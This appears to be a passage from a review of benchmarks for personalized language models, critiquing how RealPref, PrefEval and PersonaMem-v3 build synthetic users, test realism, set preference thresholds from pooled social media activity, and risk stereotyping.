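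Two experiments would help show whether the model has learned to use the histories or only picked up patterns in its training data. Researchers could train another copy of the model with the histories removed, to see how much it gains from the questions alone. They could also test the trained model on users that another model wrote. In a similar test, MemFold's training on the first PersonaMem barely improved Qwen2.5-7B's answers on PrefEval.

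### Checking the conversations for realism

Guo and colleagues ran a blind comparison between RealPref and PrefEval. They paired 100 preferences and conversations from each, using RealPref's two implicit forms and PrefEval's persona-driven dialogues. People who hadn't seen RealPref before judged which item in each pair seemed more consistent and plausible. They chose RealPref in 69% of the comparisons and PrefEval in 13%, and judged the other 18% to be ties.

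This is a clear win, but Guo and colleagues note that newer language models gave RealPref an advantage. Both sets are also synthetic, so the result shows that one seems more plausible than the other, but not that either resembles real conversation. The question also favors consistency, and invented users may be too consistent. A more direct test would mix synthetic conversations with real ones and ask people to tell them apart.

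Guo and colleagues compared RealPref with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, but only on length. WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns, 41% have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. RealPref's preference conversations have two to four turns and its filler conversations have one or two, so none is as long as WildChat's longest 3.7%. Guo and colleagues say that once they join these conversations into a full history, the distribution of lengths looks more like WildChat's. But a full history contains many sessions, while the WildChat figures describe single conversations. Even a perfect match in length would not show that people mention their preferences the way RealPref's users do.

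### Users built from real behaviour

PersonaMem-v3 bases its users on people's social media activity instead of invented biographies. Its records come from GIST-Bench, a dataset Meta built to protect users' privacy. Meta put real people with overlapping interests into groups of about ten, pooled each group's activity, and drew new users from the pool. None of the 200 users in PersonaMem-v3 corresponds to one person, although Jiang and colleagues sometimes call them anonymized real users.

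Each record contains the time, hashtags describing the content, and a signal that is either explicit or implicit and either positive or negative. A like is explicit, while watching a video to the end is implicit. The users average more than 4,000 events over 30 days. About 5% of the signals are explicit, and nearly 64% of events are skips, where the user scrolled past.

GPT-5.5 proposes up to three preferences for each event that isn't a skip. A proposed like needs an initial confidence of at least 0.75, and a proposed dislike needs at least 0.55. Each proposal also needs support from other events, where an explicit event counts as one point and an implicit event as half a point.

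| Kind of preference | Points required |
|---|---|
| Long-term, explicit evidence | 20 |
| Long-term, implicit evidence | 50 |
| Short-term | 3 |

A long-term preference based only on implicit signals therefore needs 100 supporting events. Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial on this dataset. High thresholds help avoid reading too much into a few clicks, but combined with pooling they can remove a person's unusual preferences. Suppose one member of a group of ten watches 200 videos about beekeeping in a month and the other nine watch none. The real person would pass the threshold with 100 points. If everyone contributes equally, a user drawn from the pool would have about 20 beekeeping events, worth 10 points, and the interest would disappear from the profile.

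Skips are harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked the post, been busy, or just been scrolling quickly. Jiang and colleagues never infer a preference from a single skip. If a user skips many similar posts in a short time, they may treat the pattern as an explicit dislike. Even repeated skips can be misleading when users skip most of what they see. If a user skips each post with a probability of 0.638, independently of the topic, the chance of skipping ten posts in a row on a given topic is

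$$0.638^{10} \approx 0.011$$

Across 300 topics with ten posts each, about three would look like dislikes by chance. Fast scrolling would produce more false dislikes, because it causes many skips in the same few minutes. Comparing each topic's skip rate with the user's usual rate at that time would help avoid these errors.

The records also show how interests change. Jiang and colleagues tracked 1,554 sustained interests and classified 77% as reinforced, 13% as fading, 8% as emerging and 1% as short bursts. Most RealPref users, by contrast, have fixed tastes. However, because the users in these records are drawn from pools, some of the changes could come from mixing several people's activity rather than from one person's interests changing.

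Almost all the text is still synthetic. The records contain no names, demographics or text by the users, so GPT-5.5 wrote the users' profiles, posts, private messages and chatbot conversations. It also wrote descriptions to replace the original posts, which Meta couldn't release. The sensitive life events, such as a miscarriage or a job loss, come from a list of fifteen topics, so the tests of whether models keep such events private use made-up events.

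Stereotypes can also return through the profile, because a user's job can end up predicting their tastes. In RealPref, the model writes preferences to suit a job. In PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 chooses a plausible career and a culturally consistent name to suit the preferences. Jiang and colleagues try to limit stereotyping by assigning each user varied characteristics in advance, which GPT-5.5 must follow unless the activity clearly contradicts them.

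The benchmark's link to real behaviour is strongest in the main ranking task, where the right answer is a post that the user engaged with soon afterwards. The link is weaker in the chatbot tasks, because GPT-5.5 reads conversations that it wrote itself, on behalf of users whose likes came from about ten different people.
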